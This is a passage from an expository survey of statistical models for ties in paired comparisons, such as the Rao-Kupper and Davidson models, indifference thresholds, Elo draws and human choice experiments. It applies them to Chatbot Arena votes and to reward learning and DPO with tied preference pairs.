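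The objection is weaker when many options share one ν. Hunter shows that the fitted values then depend on each option's record through twice its wins plus its ties, so a tie with a strong opponent does raise an option's value. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) nevertheless argues against Davidson's method of estimating everything together. It recommends estimating the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating the tendency to draw.

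### Dropping or splitting ties changes the steepness

Analysts who want to keep the ordinary Bradley-Terry model either drop ties or count each tie as half a win for each option. Suppose the true β is 1 and equal options tie half the time. The table gives the apparent steepness, which is the log-odds the analyst obtains divided by the true gap.

| | Gap near 0 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
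| Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties split | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Davidson, ties dropped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Davidson, ties split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dropping ties doesn't distort the curve in Davidson's model, because he designed it so that allowing ties doesn't change the odds between A and B. In the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties makes the curve too steep, because the people who remain perceived a large gap and agree with each other more than the full group would.

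Splitting ties flattens the curve in both models. In Davidson's with ν = 1, the result is exactly half as steep. The denominator $e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2$ is the square of $e^{d/4}+e^{-d/4}$, so with $p = \sigma(d/2)$ the three probabilities are

$$P(A \succ B) = p^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2p(1-p), \qquad P(B \succ A) = (1-p)^2.$$

The model behaves as if each person made two independent Bradley-Terry choices at half the steepness and answered "equal" when the two disagreed. Each choice favors A with probability $p = \sigma(d/2)$, so A wins with probability $p^2$ and ties with probability $2p(1-p)$. A's wins plus half the ties come to $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$.

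The size of the distortion depends on how common ties are. Let $t$ be the share of ties between equal options. Near a gap of zero, the apparent steepness is $1+t$ times the true one if we drop Rao-Kupper ties and $1-t^2$ times if we split them. For Davidson it is unchanged if we drop ties and $1-t$ times if we split them. With $t$ at 20%, the four factors are 1.20, 0.96, 1.00 and 0.80. (When ν isn't 1, splitting Davidson's ties gives a curve that is no longer quite logistic, and its steepness moves towards one half as the gap grows.)

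In the Arena votes, two versions of one chatbot give similar answers, so voters may well call them equal more often than they do unrelated models separated by the same gap. Splitting ties would then flatten the curve more for related models than for the rest, which may partly explain why Bakshi and colleagues' estimate for versions of one model fell when they split ties. Their main estimate drops ties, which does not bias the estimated steepness if Davidson's model is right, but only then. If voters follow a threshold instead, dropping ties would exaggerate the steepness, most of all where ties are most common.

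### The model of draws inside Elo ratings

Chess ratings have scored a draw as half a point from the start, but Elo never stated how likely a draw was. In *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) worked back from his updates to a model of draws under which those updates follow the likelihood. The model gives the squared probabilities above, with $p$ as the expected score. It is Davidson's model with ν = 1, apart from a factor of two in the scale.

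A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76. The model implies a 58% chance of a win, 36% of a draw and 6% of a loss, and it implies that two evenly matched players draw half their games. If the true draw rate is different, the ratings can still rank players sensibly, but the implied chances will be wrong. Szczecinski and Djebbi therefore add a parameter that adjusts the model to the observed frequency of draws, and illustrate it with seasons of English Premier League football.

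If the ν = 1 model is right, splitting ties also makes the ordinary Bradley-Terry standard errors about 40% too large, because a record with half-points varies less than one with only wins and losses. Robust standard errors correct for this.

### When "equal" isn't an allowed answer

In a forced choice, people must pick an option even if they are indifferent. If they then flip a coin, half of the would-be ties go to each side, so the choice probabilities are the same as when an analyst splits the ties. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, this gives an exact Bradley-Terry curve with half the steepness, so no number of forced choices could reveal that half the people were guessing whenever the options were equal. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the curve is slightly flatter near the middle than a Bradley-Terry curve, which would be detectable in principle.

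Alternatively, people who would have answered "equal" may follow their faint impression. Someone who perceives a gap of 0.2 in favor of A, below their threshold, would then choose A. In the Rao-Kupper model this gives $\sigma(d)$, the ordinary curve at full steepness. The threshold does not affect a forced choice in this case, because it only determines when a person is willing to state a preference.

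How much information an "equal" button adds also depends on what people do when forced to choose. Rao and Kupper complained that a model without ties wastes the information in no-preference answers. Take two options of equal value that would tie half the time. If people flip coins when forced to choose, a vote with the button provides twice as much Fisher information about the gap as a vote without it, under either model. If they follow their faint impressions, the button adds only about 12% under Rao-Kupper.

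### Commuters, robots and graded answers

Economists developed the idea of a threshold separately. They use the name "binary logit" for a Bradley-Terry model in which values usually depend on features such as price and travel time. In the 1977 paper *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, Krishnan added a *minimum perceivable difference* to this model, assuming that travelers perceive two alternatives as different only if their utilities differ by more than a positive constant. He tested the model on how people got to the commuter train from Lindenwold, New Jersey, to Philadelphia. It predicted the choices of travelers outside the fitting sample significantly better than the ordinary logit did.

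Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, brought Krishnan's idea to robots that learn a reward function by asking people to compare movements. A robot that picks its questions badly may ask whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, which nobody can answer with confidence. They therefore gave simulated users an "About Equal" option. Written with a minimum perceivable difference δ, their probabilities are

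$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta - d)}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A).$$

These are the Rao-Kupper formulas with δ in place of α. In the simulations δ was 1, so simulated users call two equally good movements equal 46% of the time. Bıyık and colleagues also describe how to learn a separate δ for each user. The real people in their study had to choose one of the movements.

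*Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (Seymour and Hernandez, 2024) applies the Rao-Kupper model to comparisons of electoral wards. People with local knowledge judged which of two wards had more honor-based abuse, or answered that the two were about equal. The study allowed ties because judges in earlier studies of this kind had found it tiring to choose between two wards with low levels of abuse. Judges called the wards about equal in 13.9% of 877 comparisons in South Yorkshire and 26.0% of 766 in Oxfordshire. Since ties are most common when the gap is zero, these shares imply thresholds of at least 0.28 and 0.53 with β set to 1.

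Adding more thresholds extends the model to answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) derives a model for graded preferences from random utility and includes models with ties as special cases. Suppose a person answers "equal" when the perceived gap is below 0.5, "slightly better" between 0.5 and 2, and "much better" above 2. For a true gap of 1 in favor of A, the probabilities are:

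| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| A much better | 27% |
| A slightly better | 35% |
| Equal | 20% |
| B slightly better | 14% |
| B much better | 5% |

Moving the upper threshold from 2 to 4 would cut "A much better" to 5%, even though the person perceives the same gaps. So the two video annotators, one of whom called their choice "much better" in 5% of comparisons and the other in 63%, may have differed only in how they used the words.

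### Tie rates that depend on how good the options are

In both the Rao-Kupper and the Davidson model, the chance of a tie depends only on the gap. Two excellent answers tie as often as two terrible ones if the gap within each pair is the same. Chess games don't follow this pattern. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 published games from 1995 to 2007 between players whose ratings were within 200 points of each other. Draws made up 39% of the games and were more common when the players' average rating was higher, even after he adjusted for the difference in their ratings. A plausible reason is that strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at countering each other's plans.

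Glickman's model lets the tie term in Davidson's formula grow with the average value $\bar u$ of the pair, at a rate $c$:

$$P(A \succ B) : P(B \succ A) : P(\text{tie}) \;=\; e^{d/2} : e^{-d/2} : 2\nu e^{c\bar u}.$$

The odds of a win against a loss are still $e^d$. With ν and $c$ both equal to 1, two equal players tie 50% of the time if their values are 0, but 73% if their values are 1 and 27% if they are −1. The full model also lets the advantage of playing White vary with strength. The evidence for this variation was weaker, since the 11,802 decisive games suggested at most a slight increase in the advantage among the strongest players.

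If the tie rate between chatbot answers depended on the level of their rewards in this way, ties would provide information about that level that ordinary comparisons can't. As earlier sections noted, adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes no predicted choice in ordinary comparisons, but it would change the predicted number of ties. This helps only if ν and $c$ are the same for every prompt, and some prompts may produce more ties simply because their answers are hard to judge.

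The chance of a tie can also depend on the level without an added parameter. The Bradley-Terry model follows from exponential distributions, and Baker and Scarf (2020), in *Modifying Bradley-Terry and other ranking models to allow ties*, replace these with discrete ones, mainly the geometric. The race between reasons illustrates the effect. In the original race, the person chooses the first option for which a reason comes to mind, and two reasons never arrive at exactly the same moment. If we divide time into ticks, both can arrive in the same tick, and the race is a tie. When each option has a 10% chance of producing a reason in any tick, 5% of races are ties. When each has a 50% chance, 33% are. Options that quickly bring reasons to mind therefore tie more often. Shortening the ticks brings back the Bradley-Terry model.

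### Indifference doesn't carry over

Thresholds also allow differences too small to notice to add up to a clear preference, as Luce described in 1956. Imagine a long row of cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. Someone who dislikes sugar can't taste the difference between neighboring cups, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next. Yet they clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Their indifference therefore isn't *transitive*, although ordinary utility theory assumes it is.

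Luce called preferences of this kind a *semiorder*. Leaving noise aside, a person prefers A to B exactly when $u_A - u_B$ is greater than α, and is indifferent when neither option leads by that much. Semiorders still obey strict rules:

- If someone prefers A to B and B to C, then A leads C by more than 2α. Any fourth option D must therefore be more than α below A or more than α above C, so the person can't be indifferent between D and both of them.
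- If someone prefers A to B and C to D, they must also prefer A to D or C to B. The two leads add up to more than 2α, so after swapping the losers at least one lead is still above α.

If a person's answers are free of noise but break either rule, the person doesn't have both one set of values and a constant threshold.

The Rao-Kupper model becomes a semiorder as β goes to infinity with α fixed. The noise disappears, but the person still reports options as equal over the same range of gaps. But if we add β to Davidson's model and keep ν constant, the share of ties at any nonzero gap shrinks to zero as β grows. Ties in his model come only from noise, so it can't describe someone who reliably calls two slightly different cups equal.

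When choices are noisy, the coffee pattern appears in the most common judgments. Take a threshold of 2 in the Rao-Kupper model, and let A lead B by 1.5 and B lead C by 1.5. People call A and B equal 59% of the time, and likewise B and C. But 73% choose A over C, and only 26% call those two equal. Davidson's model can produce the same pattern, because the pattern only requires a tie rate that falls as the gap grows. A developer who groups tied answers, and then merges groups that share a member, can therefore treat a good answer and a bad one as equal.

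*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists strong stochastic transitivity among the properties of the Bradley-Terry model. Adding an indifference threshold preserves a version of this property for stated preferences. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, people choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C, because the probability of choosing the better option, $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, rises with the gap $d$.

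Lioukas extended Krishnan's model in 1984 to choices among more than two alternatives. In *Thresholds and Transitivity in Stochastic Consumer Choice*, he derived the probabilities of transitive and intransitive answers. If three options have equal value, and a person forms one noisy impression of each and uses it in all three comparisons, then with α = log 3 each pair ties half the time. All three pairs tie 23% of the time. Another 16% of the time, the answers follow the coffee pattern, in which two pairs tie and the third doesn't. Lioukas fitted his model to Greek travelers' choices among three ways of getting between cities, and the estimates supported the existence of thresholds.

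## What do people mean when they call two options equal?

In the Rao-Kupper model, a person answers "equal" when the perceived gap is below a threshold. Every tie is therefore taken to mean that the perceived gap is small, but people can have other reasons for the answer. Suppose someone has two job offers, one in Lisbon and one in Oslo, and calls them equal. They may be unable to detect any difference in value. They may see that Oslo is slightly better but not care about so small a difference. They may find the offers hard to compare because Lisbon has better weather and Oslo a better salary, and they don't know how much salary the better weather is worth. Or they may not want to think it through.

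Economists speak of *indifference* when a person regards two options as equally good, and of *indecisiveness* or *incomplete preferences* when a person can't rank them. A developer who trains a model on ties needs to know why people called the responses equal. Two responses should get similar rewards if people were indifferent between them, but not necessarily if people couldn't rank them or didn't read them.

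### How to tell the reasons apart

One test is to improve one of the options a little, for example by adding €500 a year to the Lisbon offer. Someone who regarded the two offers as exactly equal will now take Lisbon. Someone who can't weigh weather against salary may still be unable to choose, even though they would take the improved Lisbon offer over the original one without hesitation.

A threshold complicates this test. Suppose the threshold α is 1 and Oslo leads by 0.8, so the person calls the offers equal. Improving Lisbon by 1.2 is noticeable on its own, but it puts Lisbon only 0.4 ahead, so the person still calls the offers equal. Improving Lisbon by another 1.2 puts it 1.6 ahead, and the person now prefers it. The semiorder rules in the previous section imply that, leaving noise aside, one value per option and a constant threshold can't produce a tie that remains after two noticeable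 improvements to the same option.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices alone may be enough to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. An axiom of the standard theory of choice implies that if a person finds both A and B acceptable in one set of options, they must find both or neither acceptable in any other set that contains both. When Lisbon, Oslo and the improved Lisbon are offered together, an indifferent person rejects both original offers, because the improved Lisbon is better than the original and Oslo is not. An indecisive person rejects only the original Lisbon offer, which violates the axiom. Eliaz and Ok build a theory of choice on a weaker version of the axiom.

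Another test is to charge for a coin flip. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because they can take either option for free. Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, let people set the probability of receiving each option and measured what they would pay to do so. In their later published study, they report that many people were willing to pay. That is evidence against indifference, but it doesn't establish indecisiveness. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, conclude that people also randomize to hedge.

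The table shows what we would expect from each reason.

| Reason for the tie | Can the person tell the options apart? | Do clear improvements break the tie? | Does longer study reduce ties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap too small to perceive | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Gap too small to matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Options hard to compare | Yes | Often not | Not reliably |
| Not worth the effort | Perhaps, if they tried | Only if they notice | Yes |

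An experimenter can also check a person's ties against their other choices. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people fifty menus of two to four gift-card bundles and let them select as many as they liked. Anyone with a favorite risked not getting it if they selected everything, because they would then receive a random item if that menu was drawn for payment. On two-item menus, people selected both items 16% of the time. A ranking that allowed ties explained at least 35 of the 50 choices for 100 of the 138 people, but no more than 25 for any of 10,000 simulated random choosers. Of those 100 people, 83 had at least one tie in their ranking. Their ties were therefore mostly consistent with indifference, but the analysis considered only complete rankings, so it couldn't show whether incomplete preferences would fit better.

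When people are allowed to postpone a choice, those who can't decide have a separate response to give. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that a model with incomplete preferences fitted better for most participants whose behavior did not fully match a ranking of all the options. In that model, a person chooses an option only if they prefer it to all the others, and otherwise defers. A comparison website with separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't decide" would collect similar evidence.

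### Lines of known length

Nobody knows the true gap in value between two job offers or two chatbot answers. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, avoided this problem by paying people according to the length of the line they chose. The longer line was always 240 pixels, the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter, and each pixel was worth about 33 cents if the trial was drawn for payment. The 113 participants could look at the two lines as often as they liked. In half of the trials, they had to choose a line. In the other half, they could also say they were indifferent, and the computer then flipped a coin for them. They knew that one line was always longer, so "indifferent" meant "you pick for me" rather than "these are the same length".

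| Gap in pixels | Longer line, forced choice | Longer / indifferent / shorter, with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46 / 19 / 36 |
| 5 | 69% | 60 / 15 / 25 |
| 11 | 85% | 78 / 11 / 11 |
| 20 | 96% | 92 / 6 / 2 |
| 30 | 99% | 97 / 2 / 1 |

People who can't perceive a gap usually name a winner anyway. At a gap of one pixel, people forced to choose did no better than chance, but when the button was available, they used it less than a fifth of the time. Each person saw this pair five times with the button, and only one of the 113 used it every time.

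At a gap of 20 pixels, the difference was easy to see and worth \$6.67, but 6% of answers were still "indifferent". These people probably weren't trying to save effort. Across all gaps, people took about 6% longer over "indifferent" answers than over wrong ones, after adjustment for the person and the gap. They also switched between the lines more often. As the session went on, they chose the longer line less often but didn't answer "indifferent" more often, so any fatigue led to errors rather than ties. Unpaid voters on a website may behave differently.

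People's answers also depended on what they expected to happen after a tie. Risk-averse participants used the button more, as did those who thought the coin tended to favor other participants.

These data also help to show how people choose when they would have said "equal" but have to pick one, which the previous section asked. The same people judged the same pairs with and without the button. Without it, they picked the longer line in 5,167 of 6,780 trials. With it, they picked the longer line in 4,708 of 6,780 trials and were indifferent in 842. If the button didn't affect their other answers, they would have picked the longer line in 459 of those 842 trials, or 55%, had they been forced to choose. The standard error is about 6 percentage points if the answers are independent.

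Under Davidson's model, the figure should be a little over 70%, because he assumed that allowing ties leaves the odds between the two options unchanged. A Rao-Kupper model with its threshold fitted to the one-pixel pair predicts 54% if people follow their faint impressions. Random guessing would give 50%. The experiment favors a threshold over Davidson's assumption, at least for lines, but it doesn't show whether people followed faint impressions or guessed.

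### Two identical samples

Food researchers can make the gap zero by serving people the same product twice. A sizable share of people still report a preference, which *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) describes as well established. The share can depend on the product.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran such tests with over 2,000 consumers. When they served identical potato chips, only about 30% of people answered "no preference", wherever that option appeared on the response sheet. The share rose to as much as 60% when the sheet offered two or three versions of "no preference". Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, served identical grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese. The last column gives the threshold that each share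 implies in the Rao-Kupper model.

| Identical samples | "No preference" | Implied βα |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, Japanese tasters | 9% | 0.18 |
| Juice, American tasters | 24% | 0.49 |
| Chips, one "no preference" option | about 30% | 0.62 |
| Chips, two or three such options | up to about 60% | 1.39 |

False preferences are consistent with the threshold model, since no two chips are exactly alike and noise alone can produce a stated preference. But printing another option on the sheet more than doubled the implied threshold, even though it can't change how the chips taste.

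Instructions have an even larger effect. Xia, Rivera‐Quintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, report that usually only 20–35% of consumers pass the identical-sample test. When they changed the instructions and questions to counteract the hint that a preference was expected, 80–90% passed. If passing means answering "no preference", the implied threshold rose from 0.4–0.7 to 2.2–2.9. Much of the apparent limit of perception therefore reflects people's guesses about which answer the experimenter wants.

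Some people who can taste a difference still answer "no preference". Lam, King and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, tested 100 consumers on drinks with 7% or 8% sugar and on chips with full or reduced salt. In their preliminary results, fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any test, and this group included both people who could tell the samples apart and people who couldn't. "No preference" can therefore mean that a person didn't notice the difference or that they didn't care about it.

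If people guess evenly in a forced choice between identical samples, the fitted gap is correctly zero. Guesses are more misleading when they mix with real preferences. Suppose half of all tasters can't tell two drinks apart and the other half all prefer A. A forced choice gives A 75% and B 25%, so a quarter of tasters seem to prefer B, although none do. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) addresses this problem by proposing repeated trials to separate people's ability to discriminate from their preferences.

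A "no preference" button removes only some of the guesses. If 30% of the people who can't tell the drinks apart use it, A gets 67.5%, B gets 17.5% and 15% answer "no preference". Of every 100 answers, 35 are still guesses, compared with 50 without the button. The current industry standard, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*, allows tests with or without the button.

Food researchers therefore often serve an identical pair alongside the real one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, used the identical pair to measure how many preferences the test itself produces. They found slightly fewer false preferences when they asked people how much they liked each sample than when they asked which one they preferred. Zhang, Halim and colleagues (2016), in *Paired Preference Tests*, collected graded preferences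 and compared their distributions for the real and identical pairs. Christensen and colleagues caution that the share of false preferences must be estimated from a very large sample, because otherwise some tests find differences too often. A developer could adapt the method by asking people to compare two light rewordings of one answer, since exact copies would be too easy to spot.

### Twelve minutes or twelve cents

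Thresholds in transport research are in familiar units, such as minutes and cents. Young and Bertram, in *Attribute thresholds and logit mode-choice models*, fitted a choice model with minimum perceived differences to data on people traveling to central Melbourne. The average respondent reacted only when travel times differed by at least 12 minutes (22%) or costs by at least 12 cents (32%). If the percentages refer to the average trip, it took about 55 minutes and cost about 38 cents. Twelve minutes is easy to notice, so the time threshold looks more like the smallest difference that matters to people than the smallest they can perceive. But commuters may have only a vague idea of how long the alternative takes, so they may not notice the difference.

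These thresholds apply to each attribute separately, whereas α applies to the total value. Suppose the train is 10 minutes faster and 10 cents cheaper than the bus. If time and cost have separate thresholds, each advantage is too small to count and the traveler is indifferent. If a single threshold applies to total value, the two advantages add up and may exceed it.

*A discrete choice model incorporating thresholds for perception in attribute values* (2006) lets the thresholds vary randomly between people and depend on their circumstances, and estimates their distribution from choices. Leaving thresholds out can substantially overstate the benefits of a transport project. If a new road saves 10,000 drivers three minutes each, a standard model counts 500 hours saved, even if no driver would react to a three-minute saving.

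In *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys*, Cantillo, Amaya and Ortúzar (2010) apply the threshold to the options as a whole and again let it vary between people. They point out that survey designers make the options close in value to get informative answers. This often leaves respondents near indifference, so ignoring the threshold can distort the estimates and predictions. Fitting the model requires a survey with an "indifferent" answer.

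Differences in people's thresholds change how quickly ties become rare as the gap between options grows. Suppose β is 1, half the people have a threshold of 0.5, and the other half have a threshold of 2. Equal options tie about 50% of the time, the same as in a group where everyone has a threshold of log 3. At a gap of 3, the mixed group ties 15% of the time and the uniform group 11%. Most of the mixed group's ties at that gap come from people with the higher threshold, so a tie between options that far apart may depend more on the rater than on the options.

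### Draws between chatbots

Elo-style rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that draws depend more on the question than on whether the chatbots are equally good. If a question is easy, both chatbots will probably answer it well.

The study used three sets of Arena votes, with 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on chatbots with web search and 30,000 on chatbots that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. Taking the votes in order, the researchers predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. They predicted a draw when the two chatbots' expected scores were within a fixed margin. They then repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws when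 measuring accuracy. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random.

| Rating system | Accuracy when skipping draws | Accuracy when skipping random votes |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley-Terry, updated vote by vote | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| Glicko-2, a chess system that tracks uncertainty | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

These are relative changes, averaged over the three datasets and over accuracy with and without draws. For Bradley-Terry on the search data, overall accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The gains are small but appear in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The control shows that they don't come simply from making fewer updates. Skipping draws also improved the prediction of draws. Tang and colleagues chose the margin that worked best when draws were used for updates, so the comparison doesn't favor skipping them.

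They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws, and the other ratings made no significant difference. The gap between the two chatbots' own ratings hardly affected the frequency of draws. Draws were slightly rarer only in the widest tenth of gaps, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

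Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly don't indicate equal ability. That is reasonable for chatbots, but people may still call two *answers* equal when the gap between them is below a threshold. A chatbot's rating is an average over many questions, so two chatbots with the same rating can give very different answers to any one of them.

Suppose there are two pairs of chatbots. In each pair, the chatbots answer 60% of questions equally well, and on the other 40% one answer is better by 4 on the model's scale. Voters follow the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of log 3, so they call equal answers a draw half the time and answers 4 apart a draw about 5% of the time. In the first pair, each chatbot gives the better answer on half of the 40%, while in the second, chatbot A gives the better answer on four out of five of those questions.

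| | A wins | Draw | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each better equally often | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| A better four times in five | 45% | 32% | 23% |

The ratings in the second pair differ by about 80 Elo points, but both pairs draw equally often, so the rating gap doesn't help predict draws even though every voter applies the threshold. The example also suggests why skipping draws could improve the ratings, since nearly all draws come from questions on which the chatbots do equally well.

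Even with a threshold applied directly to the ratings, the tie rate would fall only slightly over small rating gaps. If equally rated chatbots tie 35% of the time, the Rao-Kupper model predicts a tie rate of 32% at a gap of 100 Elo points and 25% at 200, which are relative drops of 9% and 30%. The 9% drop is within the 4–11% that Tang and colleagues found for the widest gaps. But with 55 chatbots of varied strength, the widest gaps are probably well above 100 points, so a threshold on ratings alone fits their results poorly.

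Testing a threshold on answers would require measuring the gap between the two answers each voter saw, for example by asking a separate group of people to grade them. If draws became rarer as that gap widened, the result would be consistent with a threshold. If easy questions still produced more draws at the same gap, voters would have to have some other reason for calling the answers equal, such as not caring which correct answer they got.

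## Does recording ties improve learned rewards and rankings?

An "equal" vote can mean that two answers are close, or that the voter didn't care which one was better. Developers commonly handle these votes in one of four ways.

One way to handle ties is to force a choice, so that the dataset contains none. Chen and colleagues note that annotation guidelines usually rule ties out. A dataset can also force a choice by accident. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 gave both answers the same quality score in 12.1% of the pairs in UltraFeedback Binarized, a popular training set. In one pair, two answers about the founder of the Royal Ballet both scored 8.5, but the dataset still lists one as preferred and the other as rejected.

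Another approach is to discard near-equal pairs. Chen and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 team did this in 2024, running DPO only on pairs in which one response was clearly better. Also in 2024, the Qwen2 team sampled several responses to each prompt and paired the one its reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, which makes near-equal pairs rare.

The remaining treatments keep the ties. Arena, like Christiano and colleagues, counted each tie as half a win for each option. The developer can instead give ties their own probability, using the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model.

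The choice affects a lot of data. In a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations, 29.4% of the votes are ties.

### How a tie pulls on the gap

During training, each recorded answer pulls on the fitted gap $d$ with a strength equal to the slope of its log-likelihood. For a tie, the slopes are

$$\tfrac12-\sigma(d), \qquad \sigma(\alpha-d)-\sigma(\alpha+d), \qquad \tfrac12-\sigma(d/2)$$

for half a win each, Rao-Kupper, and Davidson with ν = 1. The table sets α to log 3, so that equal options tie half the time in both models. A plus sign means that the pull increases A's lead, and a minus sign means that it reduces it.

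| A's current lead | Forced choice, A recorded as winner | Half a win each | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

A forced choice always pulls the rewards towards whichever answer got the label, even if the two are equally good, while a discarded pair has no pull. If people choose at random with equal odds, the pulls average out to the "half a win each" column. A reward model that pools many similar pairs can then still learn that the gap is zero, but a large network can also memorize the individual labels.

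In DPO, the implied gap between two responses measures only how much their relative probability has changed since the start of training. If the starting policy produces A three times as often as B, training on a tie favors keeping that ratio rather than producing both equally often. Ties therefore hold the policy close to its starting point. Because every gap starts at zero, they affect training only after the clear pairs have moved the policy.

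### Ties in translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested this on two translation tasks and one summarization task. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, so half of the pairs were ties. For summarization, they trained an ordinary DPO model on all the human comparisons of summaries. For each prompt, they then labeled the pair with the smallest reward gap a tie, which made about 15% of the data ties.

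They trained four versions with a range of KL coefficients κ. The table gives each version's best score and, in brackets, the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy at which it reached that score. The summaries column shows how often another model, PairRM, preferred the generated summary to one written by a person.

| Training | Chinese to English, BLEURT | French to English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
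|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao-Kupper version | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson version | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

(The table leaves out a Chinese-English run of ordinary DPO that scored 67.7 with translations three times as long as the reference.)

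Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered the best score on all three tasks, though only slightly for French. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO mostly avoided this drop. For Chinese, they matched DPO trained only on clear pairs, with less than half the KL divergence. On COMET, another translation metric, they also scored close to DPO trained only on clear pairs and higher than DPO trained with ties.

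The results on the other two tasks are less convincing. At a KL divergence of about 10, the Davidson version won 67.2% of the summary comparisons and DPO on clear pairs won 63.7%, but with only 256 test summaries, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. For French, modeling ties barely improved BLEURT scores. With κ at 0.5 or above, the Rao-Kupper version's translations were 20% to 57% longer than the reference. They scored at most 31 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference, compared with about 39 for the best DPO runs. The BLEURT scores barely reflected this problem. Chen and colleagues also used only one random seed, and they used BLEURT both to choose the translation pairs and to score the results.

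The benefit of ties is clearer in the reward gaps. Chen and colleagues measured the gaps that each policy implied between tied translations, using held-out Chinese-English pairs and κ = 1. After DPO on clear pairs, these gaps had a standard deviation of 7.9. A gap of that size means odds of about 2,700 to 1 in favor of one of two translations with nearly the same score. Adding ties to ordinary DPO reduced the standard deviation to 2.7, and the Rao-Kupper version reduced it to 1.7. Discarding near-equal pairs can therefore produce a model that assigns extreme odds to very small differences.

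### Ties from a language model

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyzes people who follow the Rao-Kupper model but must pick a winner, so they flip a coin whenever they would have said "equal". As with splitting ties, this makes the fitted gap too small. With α = log 3, a true gap of 2 is fitted as 1.61, and the shortfall never exceeds 0.51. In a simulation with known rewards, a reward model that used the ties recovered the gaps more accurately than an ordinary one, but the average improvement was only 0.02 to 0.04.

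They also propose a correction for datasets that have no ties, but as printed it seems to go in the wrong direction. When the true gap is 2, the votes look like those from a gap of 1.61, so the loss should shrink the network's gap before comparing it with the votes. The published algorithm subtracts a negative number, which enlarges the gap, so the fit would settle at about 1.28 rather than 2. In their experiment with a small language model, the method raised test accuracy from 53% to between 56% and 60%. If the code follows the printed steps, removing the bias can't explain this gain. All four reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of only 240 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

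For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used two language models to label ties in HH-RLHF, a dataset of over 160,000 human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Llama 3 70B labeled the two responses as equally good in 847 pairs (about 0.5%), and Qwen2 72B did so in 3,553 (about 2%). Human voters on Chatbot Arena call a tie in 29% of comparisons. The two datasets contain different kinds of answers, but the gap in tie rates is so large that the models' labels are a doubtful substitute for human ties.

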